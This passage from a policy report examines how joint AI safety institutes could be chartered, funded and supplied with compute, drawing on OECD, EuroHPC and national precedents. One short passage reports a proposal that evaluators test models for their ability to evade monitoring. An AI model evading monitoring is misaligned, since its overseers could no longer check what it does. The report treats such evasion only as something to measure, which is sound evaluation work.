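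Membership was the real obstacle, because Article 25 did not let the Council admit the United States or Canada even by a unanimous vote. In the protocol that replaced the convention, the eighteen members said they were replacing it to admit both countries and to redefine the organisation's "aims, organs, and powers". They could have changed only Article 25, but the United States probably would not have joined on those terms because it disliked the trade code. France also wanted a lighter body with a less European outlook.

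The conversion is also a poor precedent for turning an institute into a laboratory, because it narrowed the organisation's role. The OEEC had made rules and helped to divide aid, but Dillon agreed with Couve de Murville that the new body should have no executive character and would "merely be a place to talk". Such a body needs little money, and governments can join it without giving up much. An institute that moved from testing to training frontier models would need far more money and secrecy, and the OECD's founders never asked their parliaments for anything of that kind.

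### An institute founded without a major AI power

Neither the United States nor China signed the September 2026 call or the Paris Declaration, so the founders of a joint institute may well have to start without either. In that case, the accession clause matters as much as the list of functions. If only named countries or one region may join, the founders will need a new treaty to admit a major AI power, which reopens the rest of the charter. The founders of the OECD avoided this problem when they turned the OEEC into the OECD. In 1961 the European members opposed full membership for Japan, but Article 16 allowed the Council to invite any government, and Japan joined in 1964 without another treaty.

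A newcomer can still bargain under an open accession clause. The United States could ask for the end of the trade code because the other countries wanted it as a member more than they wanted the code. If it applied to join an AI institute years after its founding, it might ask the members to weaken rules on access to its companies' models, or to stop a joint training project that competed with those companies. It might instead offer compute and ask to lead the project. Nobody can say now which is most likely. Founders on either side of the argument should expect that a latecomer of this size could undo the balance they had struck.

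The opt-in projects suggest a way to bring in a major power before it becomes a member. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1999), the American regulator has taken part in the Halden project since it began in 1958. This must mean the commission's predecessor, since the commission dates only from 1975. The United States was not a full member of the OEEC in 1958. In March 1960 American officials told the Group of Four that they wanted to keep their existing association with the nuclear agency and did not think full membership was desirable. The agency survived the change of treaty anyway, and its projects continued.

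An institute's charter could therefore let non-members join individual projects on terms that the participants set. Shared testing would be the natural first project, since American and Chinese evaluators could take part without accepting the rest of the charter. Supporters of development might also want any training project to have its own agreement and budget, so that it could survive if a new member insisted on rewriting the main treaty. Opponents would have to make sure their ban covered such projects too, because a ban on what "the Institute" may do might not bind a separate company that some members had founded within its framework.

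## Legal form and who can change it

An AI safety institute's legal form affects whether it can own facilities and sign its own contracts, and who can rewrite its tasks. Eurochemic could own a plant and sign its own contracts because its founders had made it a company, whereas Halden was a shared programme on a Norwegian reactor. Turning the OEEC into the OECD took the signatures of twenty governments, but most AI safety institutes are offices of a single government, and a minister can change one with a short statement.

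### Five possible forms

The entries below give the usual position for each form. National law or the founding text can change many of them.

| | Unit in a ministry | Body created by statute | Non-profit or company | EU joint undertaking | Treaty organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change its tasks | The minister | The legislature, and the minister within limits set by the statute | Its members or shareholders, often under pressure from its main funder | National ministers in the Council of the EU, on a proposal from the Commission | The member states together |
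| How fast | Days or weeks | Months or years | Weeks or months | Months, sometimes over a year | Months for a council vote, years for an amendment |
| Property and intellectual property | The state owns them | The body usually owns them | The body owns them | The body owns them | The body owns them |
| Borrowing | No | If the statute allows it | Yes, if it can find a lender | Normally no | If the charter allows it |
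| Pay outside civil-service scales | By special exemption | If the statute allows it | Yes | If its founding regulation departs from EU staff rules | Yes, on its own scale |
| Lawsuits | Against the state | Usually against the body | Against the body | Against the body, in some cases only before the EU's court | Usually blocked in national courts by immunity |
| Foreign members | No | Rarely | Yes | Mainly countries associated with EU research programmes | Yes, under the accession clause |

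If an institute is a unit of a ministry, whatever it makes belongs to the state. If it trained a frontier model, a minister could pass the weights to the armed forces without the institute's consent. Works that US federal employees create as part of their jobs have no copyright in the United States, so a federal institute would probably have to rely on secrecy or contracts to stop others from copying its model.

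A statute can give a body much more independence. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research, has had its own Act of Parliament since 2022. The Act makes ARIA a separate legal person that may conduct research itself as well as fund it. ARIA can pay more than the civil service, and ministers cannot use their power to dissolve it until ten years have passed. Parliament could still repeal the Act, but it would have to do so openly.

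Many non-profits are legally independent but rely on one funder. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science and AI, is a charity with its own trustees. In July 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, wrote to its chair asking for a new focus on defence and national security, and made clear that future funding could depend on it. Kyle had no legal power to order the change, but the risk to funding made his request hard for the trustees to ignore. The chief executive announced her departure two months after the letter.

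A treaty organisation is better protected from any single government, and usually from lawsuits too. This immunity would matter more to the public if the organisation released a model than if it only tested models, because people harmed by the model would have to use whatever claims procedure the organisation offered. Some treaty organisations can also borrow money. The IAEA's statute lets its Board take out loans without making members liable for them, and a similar clause could help an AI institute buy compute before its members had paid for it.

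### How ministers renamed two institutes

Kyle had already renamed the British AI institute when he wrote to the Turing. He announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, according to his letter to a select committee, UK Parliament's *Letter AI Security Institute* (2025). Ten days later, he formally recorded the change in a written statement to MPs, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025): "I am renaming our AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute." No statute had created the institute, so Parliament had no law to amend and did not vote.

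The statement also said that the institute's staff would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would leave bias and freedom of speech to others. They would work with the defence ministry's laboratory and the rest of the national security community. Kyle said these had always been the team's priorities. But he also gave the institute a new criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, which the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* presented as a way to strengthen the institute. A minister who can add a crime team in this way could also add a model-training team, if the money and compute were available.

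The American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, did much the same in June 2025, when the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced "plans to reform" the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI would stay within NIST, whose statute did not change. Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used in the name of national security. CAISI's new tasks included serving as industry's main point of contact for testing, making voluntary agreements with developers, evaluating American and foreign models, and representing the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. The statement neither lists training models as a task nor forbids it, and a later secretary could add it with another press release.

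Congress would still have to fund the work. It had appropriated up to $10 million for the centre for fiscal year 2026, which would cover little of the cost of developing a frontier model.

### Where the two institutes stood in late 2026

By October 2026 the American centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that President Trump had ordered agencies in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". The new name presumably follows from that order.

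The centre's chain of command was also changing. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by the news site The Information, said the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage the centre about six months earlier. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. That story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), also reports that a new director was hired and fired within days in April, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in. The centre had also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began to ask why.

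Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. If they are right, the move also makes a training project somewhat more plausible, because a president who wanted a public model could order one from people who already reported to him, though his successor could cancel the project just as easily.

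The British institute has seen less upheaval, but it has lost its parent department. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, merged the science and technology department with the business and trade department and gave digital policy to the culture department, according to Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026). Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, wrote that Burnham had scattered responsibility for technology across government. *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026) reports that ministers admitted in September that parts of the old department had still not been assigned a place.

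The institute seems to have moved closer to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. The Cabinet Office published *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) in September, and in October it issued *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) jointly with the institute. But at the end of November, the web page carrying de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) on the institute's site still listed the institute under the abolished department. Whichever department ends up with the institute, its minister will be able to change the institute's tasks as freely as Kyle did.

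### Bills that would give an institute a statute

Some American legislators want to establish the centre in law. On 25 June 2026 the House science committee unanimously backed a bill to do so by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called that sum insufficient. He offered amendments to raise it to $100 million and to remove a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire, but withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right numbers. The centre was still using the name CAISSI in November, which suggests that the bill had not become law.

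If Congress wrote the centre's tasks into a statute, a secretary could no longer replace them through a press release. But a statute can also restrict an institute. A cap on technical experts that does no harm to an evaluation office might make a training project impossible, and Congress would have to act again to lift it. On the same day, the committee also voted 29 to 0 to put the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing and data, into law. Its members were apparently content to keep testing and publicly supported training in separate programmes.

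Britain has no equivalent yet. In November 2024 Kyle said that a planned AI law would turn the institute into an arm's-length body, one that ministers fund but do not run day to day. Two years later it was still part of a department. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that the government's October 2026 plans include changes to legislation. A month later, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) noted that the institute still had no legal power to make companies share their models and relied on their goodwill. A law granting that power would help the institute with testing, but it need not make the institute a separate legal person or cover training.

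South Korea has gone further than either country. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, expressly lets the science minister operate an AI safety institute. Because the Act uses the word "may", the minister keeps considerable control over whether the institute exists.

### Institutes inside other bodies

Japan's AI Safety Institute opened in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry. Several ministries help steer the institute, but the agency is the legal person, so it signs the contracts. The institute's work must therefore fit the agency's statutory functions and the medium-term objectives that ministers set for the agency every few years. This protects the institute from a sudden change of direction slightly more than being inside a ministry would. To start training AI models, the institute would also need the agency's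 agreement, and possibly a change to the agency's statute.

Canada divided its institute's work among different kinds of organisation. The government launched the institute in November 2024 as an office in the innovation ministry, with C$50 million over five years. Much of the research goes through CIFAR, a charity that funds scientists, and the National Research Council, a public research organisation with its own statute. If a Canadian government wanted to train models, it could pay the Council to do it without changing the institute's tasks, and opponents who looked only at the institute's mandate would miss this.

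### A network without a charter

The international network of institutes has an even weaker legal form than a ministry unit. It has no charter and is not a legal person, so it cannot own computers or employ anyone. Its members can change its purpose whenever they agree to.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in early December 2025, in San Diego, alongside the large AI research conference NeurIPS. Britain became its coordinator. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes a change of mandate as well as name, towards rigorous and comparable ways of measuring what AI can do. The new name dropped the word "safety", as the British and American institutes had done earlier that year. It also fits members that take part through a body other than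 an institute, such as the European Union, which is represented by its AI Office.

In principle the members could agree at their next meeting to train a model together, but the network cannot sign the contracts. Either one government would sign them, and would then own the weights and bear the liability, or several would have to found a separate body. The members' agreement to narrow the network to measurement has little legal force for the same reason, and does not stop any member from building models in its own country.

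### A joint undertaking under EU law

European governments that did want to found a body together could use a legal form that needs no new treaty. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, recommended this form in early 2025 in *Building CERN for AI*, its plan for a public AI laboratory that could one day work on the most advanced models, "even if it doesn't do so from day one". CFG put the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years, about €25 billion of it for data centres. The average yearly cost would be roughly a thousand times the American centre's annual budget.

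CFG began with seven requirements. The laboratory had to be able to:

- hire flexibly and pay enough to attract leading researchers
- take money from the EU, member countries and companies
- sell or license products as well as do research
- share the benefits among the contributors
- remain under public control
- admit like-minded countries outside the EU as full members
- start soon after the formal proposal

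It then asked The Good Lobby, a non-profit, to compare six existing models: CERN, Euratom, the European Research Council, the EuroHPC supercomputing body, the consortia that run shared European research facilities, and Imec, a Belgian non-profit that researches computer chips. The Good Lobby preferred EuroHPC's model, the joint undertaking. This is a separate legal body that several states or partners set up to build or run something together, in this case under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union.

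CFG rejected a treaty organisation like CERN mainly because founding one takes years. The European Research Council fell short because it cannot act as a legal entity or do joint research with companies, and its structure does not support commercial work. The research consortia are open to non-EU countries, but EU law requires them to work mainly on a non-economic basis, which fits badly with CFG's plans to license models and rent out spare compute. A national non-profit such as Imec would be subject to its host country's law, which the other members could not change.

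Article 187 lets the EU set up joint undertakings to carry out its research, technological development and demonstration programmes. The Commission proposes a regulation, and national ministers adopt it in the Council after consulting the European Parliament. No national parliament has to ratify it. CFG notes that EuroHPC was operational ten months after the Commission proposed it, but took almost two more years to become fully autonomous from the Commission.

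The ministers can normally amend such a regulation by a qualified majority, meaning at least 55 per cent of the member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. If an institute had started in this form as a testing body, the same procedure could add training to its tasks. No single government could block the change, although the Commission could by not proposing it. Supporters of development would find this far easier than an amendment that every parliament must ratify, but a small state that opposed development would not have the veto it would have in an organisation like EUMETSAT.

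CFG is probably too optimistic about hiring. It argues that joint undertakings can offer competitive salaries because they are independent, and that EuroHPC and others chose to restrict themselves. But the founding regulations of existing joint undertakings apply the EU's staff rules, so an AI laboratory would need its own exemption from the start. EuroHPC had only 36 staff in the 2023 financial year, partly because it struggled to recruit specialists. CFG contrasts the British institute, which it praises for cutting through red tape, with the EU's AI Office, which had trouble attracting technical staff. Both were units inside an executive, so legal form cannot explain the whole difference.

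Countries outside the EU could join as "full members", but they would have less control than EU countries. CFG wanted Britain, Switzerland and Canada among the founders, and pointed out that Britain had joined EuroHPC through its association with the EU's research programmes. A non-EU founder could have a seat and a vote on the laboratory's board, but it would have no vote in the Council, where EU ministers can rewrite the founding regulation. CFG suggested that strategic decisions, including changes to the membership rules, should need a supermajority of both the members and the founders. That rule would bind the board but not the Council. Britain could therefore pay for a laboratory meant only to study safety and then see the EU turn it into a developer, or the reverse. If the laboratory were a treaty organisation instead, Britain would have the same standing as France.

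CFG also proposed a lower tier of membership, with access only to less sensitive work. American or Japanese researchers might join individual programmes this way. But a country that wanted an equal say over whether the laboratory built frontier models would have good reason to insist on a treaty.

### Expansion, redirection and closure

Ministry units are the easiest form to expand. The British institute built up its staff and budget in under three years without an Act of Parliament. A minister can just as easily shrink such a unit or change its purpose. The American centre has had three names, and it lost two directors within months after its task list changed. No one could change the IAEA this easily, and its members have been waiting since 1999 for an amendment that would enlarge its Board.

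The pattern has exceptions. The Alan Turing Institute was a separate charity but still came under pressure to change direction, because the government paid for much of its work. Ministers have generally treated the British AI safety institute well, even though it has no legal protection. Legal form affects how quickly a government can change an institute and how publicly it must do so, but an institute with one funder is vulnerable to pressure from that funder whatever its form.

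A minister's power to cancel work matters more for training than for testing. An evaluation team can stop work and start again a year later without losing much, but a frontier project needs compute contracts, staff and security that last for several years. If a minister were to cancel such a project with a one-in-five chance each year, it would have only about an even chance of lasting three years (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). Foreign governments and companies would be reluctant to invest on those terms. People who want an institute to develop AI later might therefore accept a ministry unit for testing, but ask for a statute or a separate body before any large training run.

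If the institute is a ministry unit, opponents of development cannot rely on a minister's promise that it will never train a frontier model, because that minister or a successor can reverse it. Even a firm ban on the institute training one would leave the minister free to give the job to another office. To prevent that, opponents would need a law restricting what the whole government may build, and legislators are likely to find that much harder to support than a limit on one small institute.

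## Who owns the compute

A minister can add model training to an institute's tasks with a short statement, but the institute cannot train models without processors. If it must ask someone else for the machines to train frontier models, the owner of those machines ultimately decides whether it can train them. The charter's articles on property and equipment can therefore matter as much as its mandate clause.

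### How long a frontier run takes

Engineers measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Suppose an institute has 5,400 processors that can each perform 10^15 operations a second. Processors spend much of a run waiting for data and for one another, so assume that they work at 40 per cent of their top speed:

5,400 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 2.16 × 10^18 operations a second

A run of 10^26 operations would then take about 536 days, during which nobody else could use the machine.

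Britain has such a machine in Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol. It has 5,448 Nvidia processors, each with a top speed of just under 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Its advertised total speed is 21 × 10^18 operations a second, about four times what these figures imply, because it assumes less precise 8-bit arithmetic and a shortcut that developers seldom use in training. A charter that limited the speed of an institute's machine would have to specify the kind of arithmetic.

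A model that takes a year and a half to train would probably be out of date by the time it was finished. But a frontier model may need less compute than this. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations. backslashN (2026) wrote in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the figure includes the later stages of training. Another user replied that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more, because Kaplan's claim covers only "most" of the models.

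The British government already owns a machine, Isambard-AI, that could train a substantial model. It could complete a run of 10^25 operations in 54 days if the government turned away every other user. The result would probably be weaker than a Claude model trained with the same compute, because Anthropic keeps many of its methods secret. A developer also runs many smaller experiments before the final run, and these can use more compute in total than the run itself.

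### Four ways to get compute

An institute that owns its machines needs only its own governing body's approval for a training run. Its members make the bigger decision earlier, when they vote to fund the purchase. Isambard-AI cost about £225 million, but once a machine like that is running, another training run costs mainly electricity and staff time, which might fit into an ordinary annual budget. Members who want a say over each run should require their approval in the charter, because they may not get another chance through the budget. They could also restrict the purchase itself. The IAEA may acquire facilities only if those otherwise available to it are inadequate or offered on terms it finds unsatisfactory. A similar condition would make an AI institute look for computing time elsewhere before buying its own machines.

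The British institute has guaranteed time on public machines that it does not own. The ministry that pays for a machine or the committee that allocates its time can refuse a large run without taking a position on AI development, by pointing to the other researchers waiting. If the institute had a guaranteed fifth of Isambard-AI, a run of 10^26 operations would take more than seven years, and one of 10^25 almost nine months. A fixed share therefore limits training, although the limit rises whenever the government buys a larger machine. "Priority" can also mean different things. An institute whose jobs merely start ahead of others in the queue could not train a frontier model, but one that could take over the whole machine might.

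Renting from a cloud company is the quickest route. The run of 10^26 operations would use about 70 million processor-hours, or about $175 million at an assumed $2.50 an hour, which is about twice the British institute's annual budget. Renting ten times as many processors for a tenth of the time would cost roughly the same, so the institute could finish in under two months without building anything.

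The cloud company can refuse by declining the contract or invoking its conditions of use, and it may have a commercial reason to do so. Google and Microsoft develop their own models, and Amazon has invested heavily in Anthropic. A provider could avoid an open refusal by quoting a high price or a late start date. The institute could protect itself with a long reservation that fixed the price and the grounds for cancellation, but it would then pay for the processors even if its members never approved the run. A ban on owning a data centre does not stop an institute from renting one, and rent usually counts as operating expenditure, which may need less approval than a capital purchase.

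The last arrangement, access granted by AI companies, is useful mainly for testing. Institutes mostly use a company's finished models through an interface, though sometimes they can fine-tune a model on the company's machines. The agreements are largely voluntary, so the company can refuse almost any request. An institute that relied on this access alone could not train a frontier model, however broad its mandate. Founders who oppose development might like that, but the institute would also be a weaker evaluator, because a company that disliked its findings could restrict its access.

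Many institutes will combine these arrangements, for example by owning enough processors to run and modify models and borrowing the rest. But testing needs more and more compute, as the British institute found when it raised the amount its test agents could use. An institute that buys processors only for tests could eventually own enough for a large training run. One safeguard is to leave out the very fast links between processors, which large training runs need much more than most tests do.

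### How EuroHPC took on AI training

EuroHPC, the EU joint undertaking that buys supercomputers and shares out time on them, recently needed a wider mandate to use its machines for AI. It works under *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021), which the Council of the European Union has since amended twice to widen that mandate.

In September 2023 the European Commission announced that AI start-ups would be able to train models on EuroHPC's computers. EuroHPC already had powerful machines, but none of the six objectives in its regulation covered this service. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards an EuroHPC initiative* (2024) added a seventh, to develop and operate "AI factories", which are supercomputing centres with processors suited to AI and staff who help users train models. In the preamble, the Council described large-scale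 AI training as "not feasible under the current Regulation". It limited access to users proposing "trustworthy and ethical" AI in line with EU values, which leaves much to the reviewers' judgement.

The Centre for Future Generations complained in early 2025 that the AI factories were too small for frontier development. A second amendment, *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), therefore created a category of larger facility, the "AI gigafactory", which can handle very large models from development to mass use.

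| | AI factories | AI gigafactories |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal | 24 January 2024 | 15 July 2025 |
| In force | 9 July 2024 | 20 January 2026 |
| EU's share of the cost | Up to 50% of buying and running the machines | Up to 17% of the capital cost of the computing equipment |
| Who pays the rest | Mainly the host country or countries | Participating countries at least match the EU; a consortium covers the remainder and all running costs |
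| Ownership | EuroHPC owns the machines, usually for at least five years | EuroHPC owns the part the EU paid for, for at least five years, unless the EU buys time instead |
| EU's share of machine time | In proportion to its money, at most 50% | In proportion to its money |

Each amendment took about six months, a tenth of the time that ECMWF's members needed for theirs. The dates for the first amendment come from IEU Monitoring (2024) and EuroHPC JU (2024). The dates for the second come from the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025) and the European Commission's *EuroHPC Regulation amended to strengthen Europe's AI and quantum capabilities* (2026).

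The European Parliament, which had only an advisory role, backed the second amendment by 604 votes to 37. Its text defined a gigafactory as having more than 100,000 advanced processors, according to the European Parliament's *European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC)* (2025), but the ministers left the number out. At the speed assumed above, 100,000 processors could complete a run of 10^26 operations in 29 days. If the run could use only the EU's 17 per cent share of the computing time, it would take about 170 days and leave no time for the EU's other users at that site.

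A European safety institute could in principle apply for some of that time, which public bodies get free. EuroHPC's governing board sets the conditions, with the agreement of the Commission, which represents the EU, and a qualified majority of the participating member states. The Commission can therefore block a change on its own, but a single country cannot. The board can also give free time to projects that develop "open-frontier AI models" if the projects make the models widely available. That requirement would not suit a safety institute that wanted to study a dangerous model in private.

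The ministers also restricted changes to a gigafactory's purpose. Each gigafactory will have a public governance body made up of the Commission and the countries funding the site. This body must approve in advance any "significant change in the strategic purpose" of the site, as well as any change of owner. When EuroHPC's board takes decisions about the body, countries vote in proportion to the money they have committed to the site, and a decision needs 75 per cent of all votes, including those of absent members. A private consortium may pay up to two-thirds of the capital cost, but it cannot put the site to a new use by itself. Founders of an AI institute could likewise require approval for new uses of its machines, even uses that its mandate already covers.

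In July 2026 the EU invited bids for up to seven gigafactories. EUbusiness' *EU launches €30 bn AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026) put the total at €30 billion, while ABC News' *EU lays out $11.4B for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026) reported an EU investment of €10 billion. The smaller figure is probably the public share, since the EU and member states would each contribute 17 per cent, or €10.2 billion together. EuroHPC is expected to choose the consortia in early 2027, according to EconoTimes' *EU Joins U.S.-Led Pax Silica*. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) reported that the sites are due to open by mid-2028. Changing the law took six months, but the machines are due about three years after the Commission proposed them.

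### A ceiling on training compute

A charter could also let an institute train small models but not large ones by capping the number of operations in a training run. Outsiders could roughly check compliance from the number of processors and the length of the run, but better training methods would allow more capable models under the same cap every year.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They used scores from 38 standard tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. Then they assumed that capability (C) depends on training compute (F) as follows:

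C = k log F + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the training methods. The estimate of k is 0.168, an average from comparing models of different sizes that Meta had built by the same methods. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six.

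At that rate, a charter that capped training at 10^25 operations in December 2026 would two years later allow the equivalent of 3.6 × 10^26 operations in 2026 terms, or 36 times as much. Most of the restriction would be gone without a vote by the members.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' estimates ranged from no improvement to 50-fold a year, depending on which of Meta's model families they used for k. When they tracked the most efficient models instead of the most capable, their central estimate was ninefold a year, which would make the ceiling 81 times looser after two years. They also assumed that improvements help small and large runs equally. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes methods that help large runs much more, with an invented example of a 1.1-fold gain at 10^20 operations and a fourfold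 gain at 10^25. If many improvements work this way, a ceiling set far below the frontier would loosen more slowly than the sixfold figure suggests. An institute without access to companies' secret methods would also gain less than 36-fold over two years.

Founders could have the ceiling fall automatically, for example by dividing it by six each year. A limit of 10^25 operations would then become 1.7 × 10^24 after one year and 2.8 × 10^23 after two. But if efficiency actually tripled each year, the institute could effectively do only a quarter as much after two years as when it started. If efficiency rose ninefold each year, the institute could do 2.25 times as much. An expert panel could correct the number each year, although members would argue about who sat on the panel.

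Supporters of development might prefer a ceiling that rises with the frontier, such as a tenth of the largest training run in the world. But companies usually keep their training compute secret. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. A ceiling based on outsiders' estimates would therefore have been too high. McCandlish also said that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 operations could miss some capable models. Anthropic had called that figure a starting point when it supported SB 53, a California AI safety law, but since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25. Members of an institute might have to wait years to make a similar change if they had put their ceiling in the main text of a treaty.

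### A ceiling on capability

A charter could limit what the finished model can do instead of limiting compute. For example, it might forbid the institute to train a model that scores higher on agreed tests than the best open-weight model. Better training methods would not raise this limit, though stronger open-weight models would. The rule could somewhat reassure governments that fear another frontier developer, because anyone could already download a model about as capable. Researchers would still get a model whose whole training they had observed.

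But the institute cannot test a model before it exists, and might spend the money before learning that it had broken the rule. Developers can forecast one measure fairly well, the pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on this measure. Kaplan replied that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results.

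Anthropic's own models illustrate Kaplan's point. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. The companies measured loss on different data, so losses can be compared only within each company. Kaplan also worries that a limit on loss alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could create other safety problems. He would have independent evaluators with access to a laboratory's internal work judge models by their final capabilities, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI contributes to building new AI.

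A public institute would need such evaluators too. The most workable rule for its charter would probably combine a compute limit with capability tests. Runs above the limit would need the council's approval before they start, and tests at set points during a run would determine whether it may continue.

### Contracts and export licences

A company or government that never signed an institute's charter can still stop it from developing AI, even if the institute has a mandate, a council's approval and enough processors.

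Developers often train a new model partly on the outputs of a stronger one, a practice called distillation. This saves compute because the new model benefits from the compute somebody else used to train the stronger one. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate for this reason, and a ceiling that counts only the institute's own operations would miss the benefit too. A safety institute will collect an enormous number of model outputs in its tests, and they would make excellent training data. But the standard terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google prohibit customers from using outputs to build competing models.

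A company that suspected the institute of training on its models' outputs could sue. It could also end the institute's access, which would be worse because testing would stop. The institute would have to keep its test records away from its training team and be able to prove it. Open-weight models are an alternative, but their licences vary. DeepSeek released its R1 model on terms that allow distillation. Meta's licence for Llama 3 prohibited using outputs to improve other models, though Meta relaxed this condition in the next version. Founders who want the option of training models could ask companies for permission to use outputs in the first testing agreements, perhaps in exchange for a promise not to release the resulting models. Companies are more likely to agree before the institute looks like a competitor.

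Export licences give the United States some control over institutes it has not joined. American firms design most advanced AI processors, and US export controls cover these processors even when they are made in Taiwan. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped processor sales to most of the world and largely exempted 18 close allies, only ten of which were EU members. The rule would also have required licences to export the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, before most of it applied. If the rule had stayed, a joint European institute might have had to choose its host country based on how many processors that country could import.

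US licensing rules can still affect an institute that rents processors abroad. A US rule of November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule would barely affect an institute made up of American allies, but one with China as a member might have to keep Chinese companies off its machines or apply for a US licence.

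In June 2026, the European Commission signed the US-led Pax Silica declaration on supply chains for chips and AI, EconoTimes reported. This may make it easier for European sites to get American export licences, but it does not guarantee them. Export licences can also specify who will use the chips and for what. An institute that expects to train models later should make sure the licence for its first chips covers training, because a licence for testing might not be enough.

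## Security clearance, secrecy and who may take part

An export licence may name the people who can use an institute's chips, and member governments will also care who can access the models that run on them. An institute that tests other developers' models can do much of its work with staff from almost any country. If it trains a frontier model, it has to protect the weights from theft, including by foreign intelligence services. The secrecy rules that founders choose for a testing body may leave it unable to protect weights later, or may exclude countries it turns out to need.

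### How clearance works

Before clearing someone, officials check the person's identity, criminal record, finances and foreign ties, and they check more thoroughly for access to more sensitive secrets. They can do this well only when the person's past can be checked, so Britain normally expects applicants to have lived in the country for about five years before it grants the clearance for regular access to secret material, and about ten for the level above. A researcher who moved to Britain last year may therefore be harder to clear than a less able one who has always lived there.

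Someone with security clearance may read a file only if they also need the information for their work, a requirement officials call "need to know".

A state accepts another state's clearances only if it has agreed to. Such agreements usually match one country's security grades to the other's and set out how each will protect the other's documents. Ten members relying on separate agreements between each pair would need 45 (10 × 9 ÷ 2), and an eleventh member would add ten more. A single agreement among all the members is simpler, though a newcomer still has to satisfy all of them.

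International bodies face a similar test. Under older EU rules, the European Commission (2013) gave classified information only to outside bodies that guaranteed protection "strictly equivalent" to its own. An institute that could not meet such a standard might never see a government's classified assessment of who was trying to steal its models.

Founders can leave detailed security rules out of the charter and let the institute's council adopt them later. The EU set up the European Cybersecurity Competence Centre by a regulation in 2021, and the centre's governing board later adopted rules on sensitive and classified information in *Decision No GB/2024/10* (2024). The decision cites one article of the regulation as its particular basis. A similar article in an AI institute's charter would be easy to include and would let the council prepare for secret work without an amendment. Opponents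 of development should therefore notice such an article, even though it looks like routine administration.

### CERN's duty to publish

CERN's convention excludes military work and requires that the laboratory's results be "published or otherwise made generally available". The laboratory receives thousands of visiting researchers and shares data from its largest machine with about 170 computing centres in more than 40 countries. This openness suits particle physics, where there is very little to gain from theft.

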